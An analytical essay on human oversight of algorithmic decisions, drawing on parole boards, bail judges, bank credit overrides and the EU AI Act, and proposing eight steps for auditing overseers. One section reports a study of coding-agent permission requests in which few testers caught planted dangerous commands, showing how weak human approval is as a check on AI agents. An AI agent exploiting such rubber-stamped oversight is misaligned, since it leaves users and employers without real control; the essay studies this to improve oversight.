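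An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone approve the output without checking it. Discretion requires more of the reviewer, but Green cites experiments in which people struggled to tell good algorithmic advice from bad and usually made predictions worse when they overrode it. None of the policies defines meaningful input precisely, and the usual ways of encouraging it have disappointing results. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green adds that agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which is harder than making the prediction themselves.

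Green's second objection is that an ineffective safeguard does harm by making a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's supreme court let judges use COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green sees a contradiction here, because scores can improve sentencing only if they change some sentences, and courts otherwise have no reason to use them.

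Oversight also gives managers someone to blame. After Detroit police arrested a man based on a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who bought and deployed such a system bear more responsibility than the detective who used it.

Green's examples of failed oversight include officials trusting algorithms too much and too little. London police greatly overestimated how often a facial recognition system's matches were correct, while judges in several American jurisdictions overrode advice to release defendants. Both mistakes make officials more likely to use force against someone, which fits the idea that they accept or resist advice depending on which error they would be blamed for. But the mid-Atlantic bail judges mostly overrode advice to detain, so overseers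 don't always err in that direction.

### Replies to Green

Human oversight has a better record than Green's summary suggests. He acknowledges that Allegheny County's screeners caught many faulty scores. About a tenth of the mid-Atlantic judges did better than their algorithm, and Pennsylvania's parole board seems to have made better decisions when it could consult forecasts. These results show that people can sometimes oversee an algorithm well, though they don't justify assuming that any given overseer will help.

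The EU's AI Act requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a company can't comply just by warning users about automation bias, because the measures have to work. They also describe a ruling by the EU's top court about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. The court held that a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender's decision depends decisively on it, even when an employee has the power to decide otherwise. The ruling makes it harder to avoid the rules on automated decisions by adding a reviewer who approves everything.

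Proving that oversight has failed is difficult, however. One bad decision doesn't establish a bias, and people sometimes disagree on the right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose maker promises that women's selection rate will be at least 80% of men's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the system picks four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target, but picking one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter who accepts the list might be deferring to the system or might reasonably think the list is fair.

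Some regulators look for frequent disagreement instead. Green found guidance warning that decisions should count as solely automated if humans agree with the algorithm too often. Colorado's parole board would easily pass that test, and so would a bail judge whose overrides raise the failure rate. A reviewer should rarely disagree with a very accurate system, so a low override rate may mean that the reviewer is careless or that the system is accurate.

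Green would require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works. He says that if a tool needs constant correction, the agency should improve it or stop using it. That seems right for common errors but less convincing for rare ones, such as missing a credible threat that no formula includes, because an otherwise good tool will always make some of them. Abandoning the tool also leaves people to decide without it, which New York's parole board did badly.

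### When approving is the easy course

Users of AI agents seem to have the opposite problem from parole boards. An agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, such as editing files or running commands. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it acts. The user can approve with one keystroke, but refusing interrupts their work.

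Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written rules that approve some commands in advance, and 62% of users had at some point turned off the requests, either entirely or for a type of command.

Most requests are harmless, so the 97% figure doesn't show that users are careless. To find out how often people catch a harmful one, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on coding tasks. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

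Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them. The published counts imply this breakdown:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, where their review mattered most.

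Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most permission requests with the automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than real users. The experiment planted only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the check would refuse harmless ones.

Users are much less compliant about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent proposes. Plans come up less often than permission requests, and they affect whether users get what they want. Many users who reject a plan probably want the task done differently rather than think the plan is dangerous, so the figure is better evidence that people are paying attention than that they are catching errors.

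Some experienced users monitor the agent by interrupting it rather than approving each action. An earlier Anthropic study found that new users let the agent work without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. More experienced users do this more often but also interrupt the agent more, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, though The Decoder describes the increase in interruptions as small. Users who don't approve each action can therefore still supervise the agent to some extent, but the study doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

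### Where the two cases differ

| | Colorado's parole board | Users of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | About 400 regular hearings per member in 2023 | Up to hundreds of requests a day |
| Easier choice | Deny | Approve |
| Who pays for a needless refusal | The prisoner | The user |
| Who pays for a harmful approval | The victim, and the board in blame | The user, an employer or strangers |
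| What the overseer must understand | A recommendation built from 13 items | A command whose effects depend on earlier actions |

(The figure of 400 divides the hearings that produced a recommendation equally among nine members.)

Users get so many requests that reviewing each one carefully takes a lot of time, and they may be right to think that it isn't worth it. Suppose one request in 1,000 is for a command that would destroy eight hours of the user's work. The expected loss is then about 29 seconds per request. If checking a request properly takes a minute, the user loses time by checking, even if she catches every dangerous command. Now suppose the same command would also lose her employer's customers 80 hours. The expected loss rises to more than five minutes per request, so someone should be checking, but the user still has little reason to do it. A parole board member has the opposite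 incentive, since a needless denial does her almost no harm.

Many of the systems that the AI Act covers are more like parole than like coding agents. A recruiter who hires someone on an AI system's advice may have to explain why if the new employee fails, but nobody finds out if she rejects a recommended candidate who would have done well. An official who decides whether to investigate a benefit claim might be blamed for missing fraud but not for investigating an honest claimant. We therefore shouldn't predict from coding agents that people will approve whatever AI recommends, or from parole that they will resist it.

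People who oversee AI agents could get better feedback than parole boards do. A board cannot find out whether a prisoner it refused to release would have reoffended, but an engineer can often run a refused command on a copy of the files to see whether it was harmless. With agents, harm from an approved action may be harder to detect. A parolee's arrest produces a police record, but if a command quietly sends private data to a stranger, the user may think that everything went well.

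A flaw in Colorado's instrument also affects applicants in only one state, whereas thousands of people may use the same AI model, and a flaw in it can produce the same dangerous command for all of them. If 1,000 users each have a 13.6% chance of refusing that command, about 864 will approve it. But someone will probably notice quickly, because if the users' decisions are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the first 20 refuses. One report could then lead to a correction for everyone, provided that users have somewhere to send it and the company acts on it. If a permission request only stops or allows one user's command, a refusal protects that user but does little to help correct the flaw for others.

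Finally, a board member can disagree with a risk score without knowing statistics, because she can read the applicant's file and form her own opinion. A user who has let an agent work alone for an hour may have no independent knowledge of what it has done. Asking the agent to explain its work helps only if she can check the explanation, and Green's evidence suggests that explanations often increase trust without improving judgment.

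### When a power only to stop is justified

A lopsided pattern of refusals is sometimes right. Suppose an AI agent wants to delete a company's only backup, and losing data that the company needs would be 9,999 times as bad as a short delay. The formula that gave the release threshold for parole implies that the overseer should refuse whenever the chance that the company will need the data is above one in 10,000. If that chance is one in 1,000, she should refuse, even though 999 of every 1,000 such refusals will be needless.

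This reasoning can justify letting a person stop a system's actions without letting them approve actions that the system declines. Suppose a system declines 100 actions, ten of which would be catastrophic. If a person who can't tell which ones are catastrophic approves five of the 100, they will cause 0.5 catastrophes on average. If the person can only stop actions, their poor judgment will still cause delays, but it won't cause a disaster that the system would have prevented.

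Article 14 gives overseers wider powers than this, since they can reverse an output as well as halt the system. Its stop button is still a useful model, because the system must come to a halt "in a safe state". An overseer who delays the deletion of a backup usually leaves things as they were and can approve it the next day. Stopping a ventilator does not leave the patient as they were, and denying parole takes months or years from the applicant that nobody can give back. This is the main reason Louisiana's ban on lenient overrides is harder to defend than a stop button on a coding agent.

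Needless refusals add up even when each one wastes only a few minutes. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, one of which would be disastrous, and an overseer needlessly refuses 3% of the rest, losing six minutes each time. She loses about 300 hours in total. If she has the same 13.6% chance of catching the disaster as Anthropic's testers, her refusals are worthwhile only if the disaster would waste more than about 2,200 hours. If it would waste 50,000 hours, her refusals save an average of 6,800 hours, far more than the 300 she loses.

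In other settings, refusals do more harm, and the harm is harder to see. If the 100,000 actions were emergency benefit payments, the same refusal rate would leave about 3,000 families waiting for money they were entitled to. A fraudulent payment might lead to an investigation, while each delayed payment would look like an ordinary case under review. An overseer who never learns what happened to those families could go on thinking that caution did no harm.

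The possibility of an extreme harm can also justify refusing everyone if the harm of refusal is given too little weight. About 0.5% of the men whom New York paroled between 2012 and 2015 were later arrested for murder. If a murder is 1,000 times as bad as a needless denial, the release threshold is about 0.1%, and a board that couldn't tell which men were more likely to kill should have released none of them. If a murder is 100 times as bad, the threshold is about 1%, and the same board should have released them all. The right ratio depends partly on how much another two years in prison harms a man who would never have killed anyone.

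## Designing and auditing oversight for both kinds of error

Someone has to decide how many needless denials are acceptable to prevent one serious crime. If the written rules don't, each overseer will decide privately in every case. The eight steps below start with that decision, then add the records, outcomes and reviews needed to check whether overseers follow it.

A benefits agency could apply these steps to an AI system that flags some claims as likely fraud. The system recommends investigating the flagged claims and paying the others, and an official makes the final decision. Investigating a claim that the system cleared is a harsh override, and clearing a claim that it flagged is a lenient one.

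### 1. State the permitted aims and their weights

An overseer needs to know which aims may count against a person, and how much. Serin (2018), in *Summary of the Structured Parole Decision Making Framework (SPDMF)*, describes a board that lacked this guidance. When the Parole Board of Canada asked him to review its decisions in 2004, the law required members to balance public safety with rehabilitation. In practice, they had a long list of factors and no indication of which mattered most, so two members could reach opposite decisions on the same file and both be following the law.

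Whether punishment belongs on the list depends on the state's sentencing system. The National Institute of Corrections' *The Future of Parole as a Key Partner in Assuring Public Safety* (2011), written for a federal agency that trains corrections officials, describes two situations. In some states the sentence largely settles the punishment, with the eligibility date as the minimum and the expiry date as the maximum. In others the range is so broad that the board has to narrow it. Those boards should set a usual term for crimes of each severity, starting from past practice, and then check whether similar people serve similar time. (Past practice is a poor starting point if the board used to keep people too long.)

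The benefits agency should also state how bad each error is. Suppose it decides that investigating an honest claimant is a tenth as bad as missing a fraud. By the formula for the release threshold, officials should investigate any claim with more than a 9% chance of being fraudulent. An investigation does more harm if it stops the claimant's payments. If that makes it half as bad as a missed fraud, the threshold rises to 33%. The agency should also rule out other aims, such as meeting a monthly savings target.

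The drawbacks of this step are mostly political, because opponents can attack a published ratio. Legislatures therefore tend to list every aim and let the board decide how to weigh them.

### 2. Choose the default and the harder departure

The default determines the outcome when the overseer is unsure. The Bureau of Justice Assistance, part of the US Justice Department, describes a sample pretrial matrix as a guide to what a jurisdiction wants in ordinary cases. It adds that the preferred option may not be available, for example because the local agency can't supervise any more defendants. The log should record such cases separately, since they reflect a lack of capacity rather than a disagreement about risk.

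Most parole boards now use guidelines or risk tools, but *The Future of Parole in America* notes that these often don't create a real presumption of release, because members can depart from them. As the laws on presumptive parole show, a default of release also needs limits on the grounds for refusal and someone to enforce those limits.

The rule should demand more justification for decisions that overseers already have a selfish reason to make. In parole, that usually means denying someone whom the guideline recommends releasing. With fraud flags, it means stopping a payment, so the agency could require evidence beyond the flag before anyone does so, but only a one-line reason for clearing a flag.

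If each of Colorado's 934 harsh overrides in fiscal 2023 had required another 20 minutes of written justification, the nine board members would have spent about 311 more hours in total, or 35 each. That seems reasonable when the decision may keep someone in prison for another year. But overseers may avoid the extra writing by adjusting the tool's inputs until it recommends what they want.

### 3. Log every recommendation, decision and reason

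The software should save its recommendation before the overseer sees it, then save any later change to the inputs, her decision and her reason. If she can skip the tool, it should still calculate and store the recommendation in the background. Colorado's bypass button stored no recommendation. Ford found that members used it 929 times in fiscal 2023. Other hearing records showed that 828 of those cases didn't belong in the analysis, but nobody can recover the recommendations for the other 101.

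A parole board that logs its reasons for overriding risk scores could borrow categories from bank regulation. *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, divided overrides of credit scores into three types. A policy override applies a special rule, an informational override uses facts the score leaves out, and an intuitive override rests on a "gut feeling". A parole log would need a fourth category for overrides by members who accept the risk estimate but think the person should serve longer.

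A structured decision framework goes further by making members work through the same topics in every case. In the Canadian version, which Serin developed, a member starts from a statistical risk estimate. She then rates seven topics as aggravating, mitigating or making no difference:

- criminal history
- ability to control behaviour
- rehabilitation programmes
- conduct in prison
- evidence of change since the crime
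- the release plan
- anything specific to the case

If two reports conflict, the board member must explain how she resolved the conflict. She then combines the ratings with the risk estimate to decide. A 2017 revision separated factors that bear on risk from those that reflect policy, which should make it harder to present a wish to punish as a prediction of risk. The Parole Board's *Decision Making Framework Guidance*, for England and Wales, has a similar structure. Members analyse past offending, present evidence of change and the future management of risk, then decide and reflect on the decision.

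The National Institute of Corrections compares such frameworks to the checklist that pilots adopted after a Boeing prototype crashed in 1935 because its pilot had forgotten to release a lock on the controls. The checklist covered routine items so that pilots could concentrate on anything unusual. The comparison fits checking for missing documents better than it fits judging whether a prisoner has changed.

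The evaluations are encouraging but weak. Researchers in Serin's laboratory applied the framework to old Canadian files without knowing the board's decision or what happened afterwards. Overall, their decisions were 4% to 6% more accurate than the board's, mostly because they made fewer unneeded denials. This suggests that the files contained enough information for better decisions, but board members who worry about reporters or a governor might not make those decisions even with the framework.

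In 42 cases where a parolee had committed a sensational violent crime, the framework improved accuracy by 40%. This result is much weaker than it looks, because all 42 were release failures and denying parole to everyone would have been right every time.

After Connecticut's parole board adopted the framework, the share of parolees returned to prison with a new offence fell by 16 points, a relative drop of 72%, which implies a fall from about 22% to 6%. That is a very large change to attribute to the framework alone. Serin describes a comparison of results before and after adoption, so changes in policing, supervision or the people released could explain some of it. The National Institute of Corrections also sponsored tests in Ohio, Connecticut and Kansas, and the researchers called the results preliminary and promising. A trial that randomly assigned members or hearings to the framework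 would be much more convincing.

Logging is easier for fraud flags because the official already works on a computer. The software can record which version of the model raised the flag and whether the official opened the claimant's file before deciding. But a menu of reasons will be nearly useless if most officials pick whichever option is listed first.

### 4. Report override rates by direction and by overseer

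Banks have tracked overrides in both directions for decades. A credit score has a cutoff, and applicants who reach it normally get the loan. If a bank refuses someone who reached the cutoff, regulators call it a high-side override, the equivalent of a harsh override in parole. If it lends to someone who fell short, they call it a low-side override, the equivalent of a lenient one. The OCC told banks to divide high-side overrides by the number of applicants above the cutoff and low-side overrides by the number below it, the same denominators as in the parole tables. It also told them to set maximum override rates and phase out any kind of override they couldn't show to be effective.

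The same guidance addressed banks that sent applicants with middling scores, such as 190 to 210, to an analyst and left them out of the override count. The OCC considered this inappropriate and recommended treating 210 as the cutoff, so that approvals within the band would count as overrides. Alabama's parole guidelines now have a similar band of neutral scores, and an auditor there should report the board's decisions within it separately.

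The OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for bank examiners, describes banks tracking overrides by reason, by score band and by the analyst who approved the credit. It gives a made-up example but doesn't state the cutoff. If the cutoff is 650, the figures are as follows.

| Score | Applicants | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 650 or higher | 1,160 | 110 denied (high-side) | 9.5% |
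| Below 650 | 572 | 72 approved (low-side) | 12.6% |

The handbook also gives a simple test of low-side overrides. If analysts have good reasons for their exceptions, the people they approve just below the cutoff should repay better than those just above it. In the handbook's example, 8% of loans to people scoring 625 to 649 went bad, compared with 5% for scores of 650 to 674. The bank should therefore ask what its analysts thought they knew about the lower group. A parole board could run the same test by comparing people it released against the guideline's recommendation with people the guideline only just recommended releasing.

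The bank can't test its high-side overrides this way, because it made no loans to those 110 people.

These standards have loosened. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 guidance in April, but not the credit card handbook. The replacement sets no enforceable standards and leaves out generative and agentic AI, which regulators plan to ask the public about separately.

Parole reporting could easily match what banks do. Ford publishes override counts for Colorado's board as a whole but not for each member. The report on the year to June 2023 appeared in autumn 2025, a delay of more than two years, and members serve three-year terms. A quarterly table of each member's overrides would let members see their own patterns while they could still change them.

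The benefits agency could go further and assign claims to officials at random. If one official then clears 60% of her flags and a colleague clears 20%, the difference can't come from their caseloads, though it still wouldn't show which of them is right. Publishing their names might make both more defensive, so the agency should give individual rates only to the officials and the auditor, and publish the totals.

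### 5. Recover the outcomes of refused cases

Banks mostly estimate how rejected applicants would have behaved. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter from the agency that insures American bank deposits, explains that lending to applicants a bank would otherwise reject, just to improve its model, would cost too much and could do harm.

Parole boards can start more easily, because many of the people they refuse soon leave prison anyway. In fiscal 2023, 713 of the 2,369 people denied parole in Colorado's regular hearings were waiting for their mandatory release date, and 378 of those denials were harsh overrides. The state could match these 378 people to later arrest records. If 20% had been rearrested, the estimated rearrest rate would have a standard error of about two percentage points. This check would put nobody at extra risk, but the results might not apply to people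 with years left to serve.

To learn about that group, a board could grant parole to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. Suppose Colorado's board had released 5% of its 934 harsh overrides, or about 47 people. If 20% of them failed, the standard error would be

√(0.2 × 0.8 / 47) ≈ 0.058

or almost six points. The true failure rate could then plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 31%.

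A sample of that size could expose a large mistake. If members believed these people had a 50% chance of failing, they would expect 23 or 24 failures. Nine failures would be strong evidence that they had greatly overestimated the danger.

A year's sample of 47 releases would be too small to answer finer questions. The board would need about 430 releases, or more than nine years of samples, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 20% from a known benchmark of 15%. Dividing 47 releases among nine members leaves about five each, which is far too few to judge anyone. The sample could also miss rare crimes. If 3% of the group would commit a serious violent offence, there is still about a one-in-four chance that nobody in the sample would, and the board might wrongly conclude that the whole group was harmless.

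The ethical objection to sampling is serious because a parole lottery benefits the prisoners it releases but puts other people at risk without their consent. Medical researchers also randomize patients when experts disagree about which treatment is better, much as the board's judgment here conflicts with its guideline on whether release is safe. But those patients consent to the trial and bear most of the risk themselves. The lottery also treats prisoners with equally good cases differently, and the 887 prisoners not selected would know this.

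Refusing everyone also does harm. If 20% of the sample would fail, refusal would keep the other 38 or so people in prison needlessly, against the guideline's recommendation. Most of the sample would get out eventually anyway, so releasing them now would make some of the nine failures happen earlier rather than add new ones.

A lottery seems defensible only if it is limited to borderline refusals, authorized by law, and followed by normal parole supervision. The board should exclude anyone who has made a specific threat, and set in advance the number of violent offences that would end the experiment. These limits shrink the sample, so if a third of the 934 cases qualified, the board would have to release 15% of them to reach 47 people. The results would apply only to borderline cases. Members could defeat the lottery by never calling a case borderline, so the guideline should define the term,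 perhaps as the matrix cells next to the line between release and denial.

Sampling is much easier to justify for fraud flags. The agency could check 5% of the flags that officials cleared, plus a random sample of claims that neither the system nor the official questioned. It should use records it already holds and keep paying people during the check. If 1% of unquestioned claims are fraudulent, a sample of 500 would include about five fraudulent claims. That would be enough to show that fraud is uncommon in this group, but not to train a better model.

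### 6. Review refusals as well as grants

A reviewer who sees only grants of parole cannot correct mistaken denials. Reviewing denials too is not enough if the reviewer has the same incentives as the original decision-maker. Colorado's harsh override rate reached 47.5% even though a second board member reviews each regular hearing. The second member is under the same pressure from the governor and the press, and knows what the first member decided.

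A better review would randomly sample equal numbers of harsh overrides, lenient overrides and agreements. An outside reviewer would get each file with the board's decision removed and make her own. Suppose she would release 60 of 100 people the board denied against the score's recommendation, but deny only ten of 100 it released against the recommendation. Her judgment might be wrong too, but the board would have to explain why she disagreed with its harsh overrides so much more often than its lenient ones.

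The OCC also had bank examiners look for discrimination by comparing people approved by override with applicants from a protected group whom the bank had denied despite similar scores. A parole auditor could similarly pair released and denied people with the same score, then look for what distinguished them. If the only consistent difference is the crime, the board is probably giving it extra weight.

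The main cost is skilled staff's time reading files. At three hours a file, 300 files take 900 hours, about half a year's work for one person. Agencies tend to save money by reviewing only the cases that someone complains about, so they miss the kind of error that nobody complains about. In the benefits agency, appeals from honest claimants can reveal needless investigations, but nobody appeals when an official wrongly clears a fraudulent claim, so the agency has to use the random checks to find missed fraud.

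### 7. Share responsibility when a sound process fails

Some releases will fail even when the board estimates every risk correctly. To discourage members from denying parole just to avoid blame, the board or the state should take responsibility for a failure that followed a sound process. Individual members should still answer for ignoring evidence or skipping a required step.

Serin makes this argument for Canada, where the board decides on release but doesn't supervise people afterwards. A parolee may fail because of something that happened months after a reasonable decision, yet the public held the board accountable. His framework requires members to address conflicting reports, partly because a report that warned against release will look more convincing after a crime, and a member who never mentioned it will look negligent. The National Institute of Corrections also lists protecting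 boards when parolees reoffend as one of the benefits of structured decisions.

Neither source measures whether this protection makes members more willing to release low-risk people. Research on accountability gives some reason to expect that people judge better when they must explain how they decided, but this is only indirect evidence about the protection. A state could test the protection by introducing it for some panels before others and comparing their decisions on similar applicants.

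Knowing the outcome can distort the review of a release decision. To avoid this, the state could give reviewers 20 release files, half from parolees who later failed, with everything after the decision removed. If the reviewers found the same faults in the successful cases, those faults would be common practice, and board members punished only because their parolees failed would be punished for bad luck.

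Board members may treat the process as a form to fill in, and victims may feel that nobody is responsible. The state can reduce the second problem by compensating victims without requiring proof that the board was at fault.

In the benefits agency, a manager should ask which facts the official checked and what she thought they showed, whether the error was a missed fraud or a needless investigation. If the system missed an entire type of fraud, the team that maintains it should answer for that, since the official may have had no way to notice.

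### 8. Select, train and limit overseers by measured skill

Skill varies a lot among bail judges, so choosing better overseers could prevent many errors, but good overseers are hard to identify. Colorado's board granted parole 1,184 times in the regular hearings in the 2023 table, or about 130 times per member. If each release has a 20% chance of failing, a member's observed failure rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With nine equally skilled members, luck alone would put the best and worst rates about ten points apart, so a governor who replaced the member with the worst record each year would mostly be replacing unlucky people.

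Statisticians deal with this by moving each member's estimated failure rate towards the average. Suppose members' true failure rates typically differ from the average by two points. If one member's observed rate is eight points worse than average after a year, the best estimate is that her true rate is about two points worse. That could justify extra training, but hardly dismissal. The comparison also has to hold the release rate fixed, as in the bail study.

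Training is practical because few people need it. The National Institute of Corrections counted fewer than 350 parole board members nationwide, and fewer than 60 officials with a formal role in appointing them. Candidates could practise on old files with known outcomes before deciding real cases. Those files would come mainly from people whom earlier boards had released, so doing well on them wouldn't prove that a candidate could judge the people those boards refused.

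Another option is to limit how often anyone may override the score. Juvenile detention is the best-known example. When police bring in a young person, staff in many American counties score the case to decide between detention and release, and a supervisor usually has to approve an override. In *Juvenile Detention Risk Assessment* (2006), a guide for the Annie E. Casey Foundation, David Steinhart advised using overrides to detain no more than roughly 15% to 20% of the young people whose scores didn't call for detention.

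Counties can meet such a limit without detaining fewer children. Many automatically detain children for certain offences or warrants, whatever their score, and count those cases separately from overrides. Suppose a county has 100 children with low scores. It detains 30 under its automatic rules and 12 of the other 70 by override. Its override rate is 17%, which is within the limit, but it has detained 42% of the low-scoring group.

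A cap must also apply to each direction separately. If Colorado had capped all overrides at 25% of decisions, the board would have had to cut its 2023 total from 1,085 to 888. It could have done so by ending all 151 lenient overrides and making only 46 fewer harsh ones. A 20% cap on harsh overrides alone would have allowed 393 of them, instead of the actual 934.

A hard cap on overrides assumes that the instrument is right. Colorado's board proposed a project for fiscal 2017 to add missing factors to its instrument, such as how people had behaved under earlier supervision. Ford reports that the project was suspended in May 2021 because of other priorities. A strict cap would have forced members to follow a tool that they had already asked the state to improve. It is safer for the limit to trigger an outside review, which could conclude that either the members or the instrument should change.

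The benefits agency could measure skill more reliably. If an official investigates 2,000 flagged claims a year and a fifth are fraudulent, the standard error of that rate is about 0.9 percentage points, and many results arrive within weeks. The agency could also add test files with known answers, including honest claims that look suspicious, to see which errors she catches. But it shouldn't copy the 20% cap, because if nine in ten flags concern honest people, officials who could clear only 200 of every 1,000 would have to investigate at least 700 honest claimants.
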